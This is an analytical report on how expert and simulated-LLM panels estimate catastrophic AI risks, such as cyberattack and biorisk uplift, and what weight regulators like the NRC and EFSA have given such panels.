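The domains are certainly not independent. If a company rushed out an AI system to beat a competitor and terrorists used it to design a pathogen, the resulting epidemic could count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities and weapons all at once. The domains may also share causes. Imagine a 20% chance that AI development goes badly wrong in some general way, in which case each of the 18 domains has an even chance of a catastrophe. Each domain still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at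 least one catastrophe is now

20% × (1 − 0.5¹⁸) ≈ 20%.

The same 18 answers are therefore compatible with an overall risk of 20% or 85%, so an official who adds up the risks across domains, or treats them as separate dangers, could be badly misled.

Splitting a risk into named routes also tends to raise the total estimate, as support theory predicts. On this panel, different people rated different domains, so the combined answers could be inconsistent even if each person's beliefs were not, and nobody had much reason to notice what the answers implied together. The organisers could test for this effect by asking every panellist for the chance of a catastrophe from any of the 24 domains. If half the panel answered before seeing the list and half afterwards, the difference would show how much the list had raised estimates.

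The team mainly wanted to rank the risks, and a ranking can still be right if errors inflate every domain's score equally. But the top five domains were effectively tied, with scores between 3.44 and 3.49 on the five-point severity scale. The order also depends on the question asked. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th by severity but eighth when all the experts, whatever their speciality, picked the three domains that worried them most.

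### From benchmark scores to expected harm

Asking experts about each part of a risk makes it easier to see where the overall estimate comes from. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, does this with the IDEA protocol, the shortened Delphi in which experts estimate, discuss and estimate again. Murray, Quarks and colleagues applied SaferAI's method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states.

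Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that every step of an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt. Experts estimate each step's chance of success assuming the previous step succeeded.

The analysts first use incident reports and case studies to describe a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. They then pick about five tasks of increasing difficulty from a benchmark. For each task, they ask the experts to suppose that an AI system can reliably solve that task but nothing harder, and to estimate the factor for criminals with full access to the system. The answers link benchmark scores to factors, so when a new AI system scores higher, the analysts can look up the corresponding risk without reconvening the panel.

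Here is an invented example:

| Factor | Without AI | With an AI that solves the chosen task |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per group per year | 40 | 60 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $50 million | $173 million |

No factor rises by more than 60%, but the expected damage is about three and a half times as high.

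SaferAI used a human panel for only one of the nine models, which covered ransomware attacks on small companies. It approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert was asked for up to 50 sets of estimates, covering ten factors across five tasks, and had to give reasons for them. Superforecasters ran the discussion between rounds.

The experts agreed much more closely about probabilities than about quantities such as the number of attackers, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. One expert gave a value that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently ignoring the baseline. Another gave the same answer for all five tasks linked to a factor. On a panel of nine, slips like these can noticeably change the result.

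Outside review may catch some errors in the baseline figures. Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one model, along with the reasons for them, before sending it to a cybersecurity expert for comment. He objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one reviewer, who was checking estimates for a world without AI, where there is some data.

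The link between benchmarks and real attacks is the weakest, because nobody has data on it. One of the two benchmarks, Cybench, consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. SaferAI found no suitable benchmark for tricking people, so even its phishing model relies on tests of technical hacking. The models also leave out improvements in defences and assume that attackers can get around an AI system's safeguards, which would make the estimates too high. They omit new kinds of attack and probably understate rare, enormous losses, which would make the estimates too low. Murray, Quarks and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and think the models are more useful for comparing risks.

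### How errors multiply

Multiplying the factors also multiplies their errors. In the invented example, let each of the four no-AI factors be uncertain threefold either way, so that the number of criminal groups, for instance, is probably between 17 and 150. If the errors are independent, some factors will be too high and others too low, and the errors will partly cancel. On a logarithmic scale, four independent errors of the same size combine to √4 times one of them:

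√4 × ln 3 = 2 ln 3 = ln 9.

The expected damage is then uncertain by a factor of about nine in either direction. If the errors are fully shared, so that all four factors are too high or too low together, none of the error cancels and the uncertainty is a factor of 3⁴, or 81. If the errors are partly shared, the factor is 3 raised to the power √(4 + 12r), where r is the correlation between any two of the errors.

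| Errors | Uncertainty either way | Range around $50 million | Average damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9-fold | $5.6 million to $450 million | $120 million |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 32-fold | $1.5 million to $1.6 billion | $470 million |
| Fully shared | 81-fold | $0.6 million to $4.1 billion | $1.8 billion |

The last column treats $50 million as the middle estimate and the threefold ranges as 90% ranges, and assumes that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The average is above the middle estimate because an error can raise the estimate by billions but lower it by at most $50 million. An analyst's assumption about shared errors can therefore change the average about fifteenfold while the experts' answers stay the same.

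Shared errors are quite likely in these models. An expert who overrates what a solved hacking puzzle means for real criminals will probably set all the factors too high. SaferAI partly accounts for this by drawing all the factors in each simulation from the same expert, which keeps a pessimist's answers together. This captures differences between the experts but not a mistake that all nine make. In the human panel's results, the average total risk was above the middle half of the simulated values, as happens when a few extreme combinations dominate the average.

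The factors can also be linked. If attacks succeed more often, more criminals will probably attempt them, but SaferAI's method does not model that connection. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, says that most current models assume independence and that this is rarely justified. It also points out that the number of pairs that could be correlated grows quickly, from ten with five parameters to 45 with ten. A panel that already has to give 50 sets of estimates can hardly be asked to estimate these correlations as well.

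### Biological risk from language models

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). It asked them for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how particular AI capabilities would change that chance.

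The median expert's answer was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI would match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test by early 2026. Most participants did not expect that until after 2030. In April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched such a team.

The two medians are consistent with each other. Someone who gives a 0.3% chance overall and a 1.5% chance if the capability arrives can give the capability at most a 20% chance of arriving in time, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. Most of the panel thought the capability was years away, which fits this limit, but they were mistaken about how soon it would arrive.

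Taken literally, the panel's answers mean that the median expert should now put the risk at about 1.5%. But when the institute surveyed forecasters again, some time after August 2025, their median for 2028 was still 0.3%. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the answers of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The two panels differed in make-up, and the later question also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion of damage, which should if anything have raised the answers. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that people are poor at predicting how much a capability will worry them when it arrives.

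The later survey also asked for a forecast that researchers could check. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. These were the forecasts of how many would complete all three core tasks:

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
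|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters' median | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

In groups of that size, the results amount to about five successes in one group and four in the other. They don't rule out some help from language models, but the typical forecast of 27% was clearly too high, since it would have meant about 20 successes. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, though 17 people are too few to say much about virologists in general.

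One panel expected high scores on a written test later than they came, and another overestimated the practical help that the same generation of AI would give. A panellist who knew in advance that o3 would match the virologists might well have forecast the laboratory trial even less accurately. SaferAI's experts also have to account for this difference between test scores and practical help when they infer real attacks from benchmark scores.

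Learning the result changed the risk estimates only slightly. Of the 65 forecasters who answered a follow-up survey, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their median estimate was 0.7% for a scenario in which a future trial found a success rate of 25% with language models and 5% without.

The 2025 panel also estimated the effect of precautions. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and at 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. These answers are easier to use than the corresponding ones from the 272-expert Delphi, whose experts had to guess what "pragmatic mitigations" meant.

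Even the panel's higher figure, 1.5% a year, is well below the Delphi's. It comes to about 7% over five years, for a threshold of 100,000 deaths. The Delphi's estimate for weapons and cyberattacks was 21%, for a threshold of a million deaths. Either the Delphi's experts were much more pessimistic, or they were mostly thinking of financial losses and other kinds of attack.

### Language models as panellists

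SaferAI's nine experts had time to estimate only one risk model, which covered ransomware. For the other eight, SaferAI used estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to play five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds. The simulated experts also estimated the ransomware model, and their probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected AI to increase the total risk by much more than the simulated experts did, sometimes over ten times as much.

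The simulated panel also produced some odd results. It sometimes predicted that an AI system able to solve a harder task would help criminals less. In two of the nine models, giving attackers current AI lowered the expected damage, partly because the simulated experts thought unreliable tools would hinder skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which cut off the largest losses and so lowered the average, regardless of whether AI helps attackers.

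Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested the idea more thoroughly, using a language model as both mediator and panellists. Since nobody knows the answers to most risk questions, they first used questions they could check. They hid one AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked simulated experts to estimate it from the other systems' scores. Estimates from panels using GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about 4.5 to 6 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points when the other systems' average score was used as the prediction. The simulated experts' ranges were much less reliable, and contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

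They then repeated, with simulated panels, three studies that had used human experts. In one, two human panels' estimates of the chance that criminals with AI could develop malware had differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1's panel was within 5 points of the more worried human panel. On sea-level rise, the simulated panels' middle estimates for 2050 under high warming were about half the human experts'. For 2300, the two language models' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6.

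A language model's agreement with experts is weak evidence that its estimates are accurate, because it learns from what experts have written and may repeat their mistakes. The COVID-19 panel in early 2020 similarly repeated the mistakes of the epidemic models its members had read. The language models may also have been trained on the ice-sheet study's results, which came out before their training ended.

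Errors shared within a simulated panel are a bigger worry, because averaging doesn't cancel them. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging five panellists reduces error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones, and a hundred panellists are equivalent to only about 1.25. Lorenz and Fritz found that different personas on the same language model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and by 0.5 after seeing the mediator's summary. The same persona on different language models differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards. A simulated Delphi that uses one language model will therefore reach a near-perfect consensus even when its estimate is wrong.

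Using several language models helps, but they can make the same mistake. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study, the briefing put the share of victims who pay at 30% and their average payment at $550,000. The question was about the amount paid, but four of the five simulated experts on each panel multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers were within 6% of the human median.

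Rerunning the simulated panel cost very little and avoided waiting months for busy specialists. It also let Lorenz and Fritz add newer satellite-era measurements to the ice-sheet briefing, which lowered GPT-5.1's middle estimates by 11% to 28%. But the ransom error stood out because human experts had already answered the same question. For the eight models that SaferAI filled in by simulation, it had no human panel for comparison, only one cybersecurity expert who looked for implausible values. Giving even a small human panel a random sample of those questions would show how often the simulated experts had agreed on a wrong answer.

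## What weight regulators have given panels, and what AI bodies could give them

Long before SaferAI, nuclear and food-safety regulators used experts' numbers mostly as inputs to a larger calculation. They have someone other than the panel decide how much risk is acceptable.

### Reactor accidents

In 1990 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published *Severe Accident Risks*, a study of the risks at five nuclear power plants. Severe accidents were too rare to estimate every risk by counting them, so the study used seven panels of three to ten experts. One panel, for example, estimated the pressure at which a containment building would fail, and another estimated how much radioactive material would escape.

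The panels answered only questions that were very uncertain, likely to affect the total risk, and not covered by widely accepted data. Plant records and other published data supplied many of the most important accident frequencies. Experiments and computer simulations informed much of the rest, including the experts' answers.

The experts had one to four months to prepare, and some ran their own calculations. They then met to explain their methods but did not discuss their numbers, because the NRC feared that people would conform. Each expert gave probabilities in an interview, usually alone with two analysts, and later checked the written record. The analysts averaged the answers with equal weights. The NRC also documented how project staff, acting as panellists, had judged other important issues.

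Outsiders reviewed the study before the NRC relied on it. Comments on a 1987 draft led to substantial changes, and two groups then reviewed a second draft. The final version still includes a caution about any estimated risk of one in ten million per reactor-year or less, because events that nobody had studied could matter more at that level. Averaging estimates from more experts can't correct for events left out of the study.

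The NRC later asked experts how often pipes would break and drain a reactor's coolant. *Review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of the Draft NUREG Report* (Brothers, 2005) described other ways to combine their answers and recommended sensitivity analysis, or recalculating the result under different assumptions.

### Earthquakes

The NRC also has to know how strong an earthquake a reactor might face, including earthquakes rarer than any in the local records. In 1997, a committee wrote rules for expert studies of this hazard, because regulators wanted more consistent results from one study to another.

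Under the NRC's 2018 version, specialists evaluate all the relevant data, models and methods, and may collect new data. They then build a model of "the center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations", which must include the best estimate and the less popular views that a competent scientist could defend.

The team records dissent in a logic tree, a diagram with a branch for each defensible model. Suppose two models of how the ground shakes are defensible, but one fits the data better. The team might give them weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and calculate the hazard under each. It can then work out how much of the total uncertainty comes from that disagreement, so the regulator can see whether more research is worth paying for.

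Independent reviewers follow the study from the start and check that the team considers the evidence without bias and documents its reasons. The study is not complete until the reviewers write a closure letter.

The rules also recognize that a study can go out of date. To decide whether an old study needs updating, a small team does a simpler one with the latest information and compares the results. In 2005, NRC staff began to examine what higher estimates of earthquake hazard meant for plants in the central and eastern United States, according to the NRC's *Implications of Updated Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Estimates*. In March 2012, a year after the Fukushima disaster, the NRC asked operators to re-evaluate the earthquake hazard at every US nuclear plant. The new estimates described the shaking, so engineers still had to work out what each plant could withstand.

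### Food safety

In the European Union, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses risks from food, and the European Commission is mainly responsible for deciding what to do about them. EFSA's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) explains how panels can fill gaps in the evidence for an assessment.

A working group first searches published studies and databases. It then quickly estimates every uncertain quantity in its model and varies each one to see how much the answer changes. If doubling one quantity adds 1% to the estimated number of illnesses and doubling another adds 80%, only the second is worth a full panel.

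EFSA describes three protocols: Delphi, Cooke's method, and the Sheffield method, in which a facilitator helps experts at a meeting agree on a single distribution. It does not say which is best, because studies comparing such methods contradict one another. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* found that almost no choice of method has much empirical support. An official protocol makes a panel easier to check but does not guarantee accurate answers.

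When experts strongly disagree, EFSA recommends publishing each group's distribution alongside a mathematical average. It warns that forcing agreement would confuse consensus with certainty. It also recommends rerunning the assessment with slightly different distributions, because an expert might give different answers on another day. The Commission should know if a small change reverses the conclusion.

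Later EFSA rules require every assessment to state which uncertainties its scientists found and how these affect the conclusion. EFSA has continued to train people in the 2014 methods (Sahlin et al., 2024, *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation*).

### Morgan's conditions

Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has run many elicitations on climate and energy. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* (2014), he objects to treating a panel as a cheap substitute for research, but considers one useful when policymakers must decide before the research can be finished.

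His first condition is that someone can predict the thing in question. People can know a lot about a subject without being able to forecast it, and he is most doubtful when the outcome depends on how individuals and societies behave. Much of AI risk depends on such behavior. A biologist may be able to judge whether a set of instructions would work, but the chance of an attack also depends on how many people want to carry one out.

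Morgan also insists that experts state probabilities as numbers. When senior members of a US government science advisory board translated "likely" into probabilities, their minimums for the word varied by a factor of 10,000. The probabilities they gave for "likely" and "not likely" overlapped.

However, he generally opposes combining experts' answers, especially before feeding them into a non-linear model. Suppose damage is the product of two factors. One expert thinks both factors are 10 and another thinks both are 1, so they estimate the damage at 100 and 1. An analyst who averages each factor first gets 5.5 × 5.5, or about 30, which neither expert believes. Running the model separately for each expert would show an official that the decision depends on which of them is right.

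The NRC did combine its experts' answers, because it needed an overall risk estimate for each plant. These positions are easier to reconcile if the regulator publishes the combined result alongside each expert's results.

### Foresight without a clear user

Japan's foresight surveys show how little influence a panel can have when no particular decision depends on it. *Perceptions of Domain Experts on Impact of Foresight on Policy-Making* (Yoda, 2010) surveyed 561 scientists and engineers from five exercises held between 1996 and 2007. Almost 80% thought the exercises had too little effect on policy. Among participants in the sixth national Delphi, 11% rated its effect as strong or moderately strong, and more than 40% rated it as weak or moderately weak.

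Sometimes the results came too late. The sixth survey's second round took place in December 1996, five months after the government had adopted its first five-year science plan. The seventh survey's second round came only three months before the next plan.

Under 5% of respondents blamed the method for the lack of influence. About half or more blamed a lack of government effort, and a similar share blamed a lack of public interest. In interviews, one panel member compared the Delphi to a dictionary and said that ministries had more detailed studies, designed for their own policy questions. By contrast, everyone Yoda interviewed about two exercises designed for the government's "Innovation 25" strategy said that the strategy had used the results.

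These are participants' impressions, and they may be too negative. University researchers saw less influence than people in companies did, and they were over-represented because their email addresses were easier to find. Still, the contrast with the NRC is sharp, since its analysts knew before asking each question which gap in the model the answer would fill.

### What AI rules ask for

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to the older regulators' approach. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Makers of the most advanced models who sign its safety chapter agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm. They may give a number, a range or a word such as "moderate", though Morgan would consider a word inadequate.

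The code lists expert panels and forecasts of general trends among its sources of information, but does not require a panel. Companies must also estimate when they will build a model that reaches a new risk tier, and may use surveys and combined forecasts to do so. They define the tiers themselves, mainly by what a model can do.

The *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition came out in February 2026, summarises research for governments. Its advisory panel, with members nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, reviews the report and does not produce probabilities. The report discusses forecasts and experts' disagreement about catastrophic risks, but gives no overall probability of catastrophe and makes no policy recommendations.

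Companies' own safety frameworks mostly rely on capability thresholds too. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, requires stronger safeguards for a model that could give novices meaningful help with making a biological weapon. The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy called for informal staff forecasts of how much a model's test results might improve before the next round of testing. Outside experts may help design or judge such tests, but neither company used a panel's estimate of the probability of catastrophe as the trigger for stronger safeguards.

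California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework that includes thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. "Foreseeable and material" implies some minimum probability, but the law doesn't give one. New York's RAISE Act also relies on published frameworks, and neither law requires an expert panel.

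A Californian company could not use the 272-expert Delphi's figures directly, because that study set much higher thresholds and did not limit them to one incident.

### Whether a probability should trigger a duty

A legislature could go further and require companies to act once a panel's estimate exceeded a set level. The best argument for this is that capability thresholds already contain judgments about probability. Anyone who decides that a model needs no extra safeguards until it can help a novice make a weapon has judged the risk from weaker models to be acceptable. If that judgment were written down as a probability, such as 2%, other experts could challenge it and researchers could compare it with later evidence.

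But a trigger needs more precision than panels have shown. Suppose that in early 2025 a law had required new safeguards once experts put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic above 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity experts gave a conditional forecast of 1.5%, which would have triggered the requirement. After the condition had been met, a similar panel put the risk at only 0.3%, too low to trigger it.

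The choice of experts can also decide the outcome. In the 272-expert Delphi, the mean estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from false information was 12.8%, with a 95% interval from 8.9% to 18.1%. If the trigger for action were 10%, a different sample of similar experts might have produced the opposite result.

Once money depends on a panel's estimate, companies and campaigners will have a reason to influence it. Suppose the threshold for action is 10% and a panel of 40 has a mean estimate of 8%. One member could lift the mean to 10.3% by raising her answer from 8% to 100%. Lowering a mean of 12% below the threshold is harder, because if everyone had answered 12%, seven people would have to change their answers to zero. Using the median would make both kinds of manipulation more difficult, but it could also leave a well-informed minority with no influence on the result.

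MIT Sloan argues that anonymous answers, reported only in aggregate, limited the influence of individual interests on the Delphi. Anonymity protects experts from an employer's disapproval, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether experts with a financial stake answered differently.

The third objection is that a panel may present its values as facts. In an elicitation about two flame retardants, some experts argued on ethical grounds for restricting the chemicals without waiting for more proof of harm. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks* treats hearing such minority views as an advantage, but also reports that the experts had different ideas of what counted as a policy action. Their ethical views may be worth hearing, but knowledge of toxicology gives them no special authority to settle the ethical question.

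### Is a 10% risk intolerable?

Neil Thompson, who directs the MIT group behind the Delphi, told MIT Sloan that people would find a 10% risk of catastrophe intolerable in nuclear power or aviation. That depends on whether the 10% applies to one plant or to a whole industry.

For one plant he is clearly right. In an example from the NRC's 1990 study, the mean frequency of damage to the reactor core was 4.1 in 100,000 per year from failures inside the plant, and 19 in 100,000 from earthquakes under one set of hazard estimates. Together these give about a 0.12% chance of core damage over five years, and most core damage would be far less serious than a catastrophe.

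The Delphi's figures, however, cover AI worldwide. If a hundred reactors each independently had that plant's risk, the chance of at least one damaged core in five years would be about 11%. By common estimates, Chernobyl and Fukushima each cost more than $100 billion, enough to meet the Delphi's financial threshold. Two such accidents in roughly 72 years of nuclear power imply a similar figure, about a 13% chance in any five years, though a base rate from two cases is very rough.

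So the world has lived with a risk of about this size from nuclear power, at least by the $100 billion measure, though people didn't necessarily find it tolerable. After Fukushima, Germany sped up the closure of its reactors and the NRC ordered its review of earthquake hazards. A 10% chance of a million deaths would be far worse than the nuclear risk.

Whether a risk is tolerable also depends on how much it would cost to reduce. Suppose a safeguard would halve the chance of a $100 billion loss. If it costs $1 billion, it is worth buying when the chance of the loss without it is above 2%, since half of 2% of $100 billion is $1 billion. If it costs $10 billion, the chance has to be above 20%. A 10% chance would therefore justify the safeguard at $1 billion but not at $10 billion, unless people are willing to pay extra to avoid very large losses.

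Regulators usually decide how much risk is acceptable openly and separately from the risk estimate. In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals under which a plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' existing risk of accidental death or fatal cancer. Analysts can then compare a plant's estimated risk with the goal. AI has no equivalent goal, so there is no official limit to compare with a panel's risk estimate of 10%.

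### Ranking, model inputs and triggers

| Use of the panel | What has to be right | Evidence a regulator would need |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking risks | The order, or at least which risks belong near the top | A similar order from another panel and with different wording |
| Supplying inputs to a model | The range for each quantity, and how the quantities are linked | Good scores on similar seed questions, and a sensitivity analysis |
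| Triggering a duty | The probability itself, especially near the threshold | A record of accurate probabilities at that level for similar events |

Ranking risks needs the least evidence, because the probabilities can be wrong as long as the order is right. A ranking can help officials decide, for example, which risks to research first, but they should treat near-ties, such as the Delphi's top five, as ties.

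The NRC and EFSA usually want model inputs from panels. Errors matter more in this use because they multiply, but the analyst can see which inputs affect the result most and replace them with data as it becomes available. The AI models are weaker than the nuclear ones in this respect, because AI researchers have no equivalent of plant failure records to show how benchmark scores relate to real attacks.

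Using a panel's forecasts to trigger regulatory action requires evidence that those forecasts are accurate, and such evidence hardly exists. Suppose a panel gives many events a 10% chance when the true rate is 5%. An 80% chance of detecting that error would require about 180 independent resolved questions. A panel could collect that many resolved forecasts of ordinary events within a few years, but not of AI catastrophes.

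A panel's estimate could more reasonably trigger an investigation. If a regulator had to commission tests or hold a hearing whenever the panel's median estimate, or the estimates of a large minority, passed 5%, a false alarm would take up some staff time. The panel could also help choose an observable trigger, such as a result in a trial with novices. Test scores alone are a risky choice, since AI matched virologists on written tests before it gave novices any measurable help in the laboratory.

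### Safeguards

Seed questions are the main safeguard for panels that supply model inputs. EFSA recommends choosing seed questions similar enough to the target questions that experts reason about both in the same way. For example, a cybersecurity panel could estimate last quarter's ransomware payments before an insurer publishes them. Cooke complains in his note *Validation and Expert Judgement* that organisers too often skip such testing.

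Publishing every expert's distribution under a code name lets outsiders calculate a median, look for a cluster of extreme answers and run the model with one expert's answers at a time. The organiser should also publish the exact wording of the questions.

Panellists can declare their interests and stay anonymous. The organiser could list employers, funding and shareholdings by category, then report whether people with a stake gave higher or lower answers. The NRC went further by recruiting its panels from industry, universities, and its own staff and contractors. This mix makes it less likely that everyone on the panel leans the same way, though it doesn't remove bias.

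Questions that resolve within a year can test parts of a long-range forecast. An expert who expects AI to cause a disastrous cyberattack by 2030 presumably also expects smaller changes by the end of 2027, such as more attacks by unskilled criminals or faster use of newly discovered software flaws. If none of these happens and her estimate stays the same, she should explain why. The organiser has to write these questions before the outcomes are known, or people will choose the signs that support their views.

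Repeat panels are more urgent for AI than for earthquakes, since AI capabilities can arrive years before a panel expects them. An AI body could copy the NRC's approach by running a small panel every six months and a full one whenever the small panel's answers had changed enough. It should keep about half the members each time and report the returning members' answers separately. Otherwise, readers couldn't tell whether the average had changed because experts changed their minds or because the panel had different members.
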